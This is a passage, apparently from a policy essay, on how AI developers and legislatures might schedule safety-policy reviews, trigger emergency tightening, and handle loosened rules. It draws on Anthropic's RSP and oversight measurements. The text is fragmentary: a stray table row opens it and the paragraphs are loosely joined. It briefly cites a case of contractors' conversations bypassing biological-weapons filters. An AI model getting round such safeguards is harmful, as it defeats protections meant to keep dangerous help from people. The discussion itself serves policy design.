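| Clarifications | Publishes them together, twice a year | Saves fixed costs and gives readers a stable text | A loosening can pass for a clarification |

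Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators, including METR, access like that of its employees, which could let the evaluators check the figures and raise the alarm themselves. None of these measures would have revealed that models were becoming good at breaking codes, so staff also need a simple way to report dangers that nobody is measuring.

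The reviews follow the three-month interval from the earlier example, or a shorter one if the policy was close to the edge of the band at the last review. Every second review could coincide with a Risk Report to save work, since both need much of the same evidence. At the first review after each major release, reviewers should also consider what the policy will need to cover until the next release, so that it is set ahead of the trend.

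The developer should write the triggers for emergency tightening in advance. They might include a test result above a set level, a safeguard bypass that outsiders can reproduce, or the discovery that a safeguard had not been running. The last trigger would have applied when Anthropic found that contractors' conversations had bypassed its biological weapons filters. Because the list will be incomplete, the officers should also be able to act on other dangers. For any emergency measure, they should publish the conditions for lifting it. The measure ends after 90 days unless the board confirms it. Under these rules, a release pause that began on November 30, 2026 would end on February 28, 2027 unless Anthropic's board extended it, and the company would already have published the standard that its classifiers had to meet.

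If the developer wanted to loosen a rule, the outside reviewer would use the confidential evidence to compare the old and new wording. The notice period gives other people time to object before a model is released under the looser rule. The developer could shorten the notice period if the existing safeguard was causing serious harm, but not because a competitor was about to release something.

The same comparison would catch changes that loosen the rules but are labeled as clarifications, provided it also covered models in development. A correction that makes people safer should not wait for the next batch.

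Anthropic published the new AI research threshold in version 3.4 of its RSP on July 8, 2026, and it took effect the same day. Under this rule, the change would have needed 60 days' notice because the new wording was harder to meet, so it would have taken effect on September 6. The August Risk Report would then have assessed Anthropic's models under the old wording, and the November determination would have used the new one. Readers could have compared the two, but the company would have spent two more months with a definition it considered faulty.

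Legislatures can't meet every three months to review one law, so they would have to delegate most of this schedule. They could write the review dates and the procedure for loosening thresholds into the law, and let an agency tighten a threshold temporarily. The European Commission can amend the threshold in Article 51, but the months allowed for objections make this too slow for emergencies. It could designate a single model faster, if someone has told it about the model.
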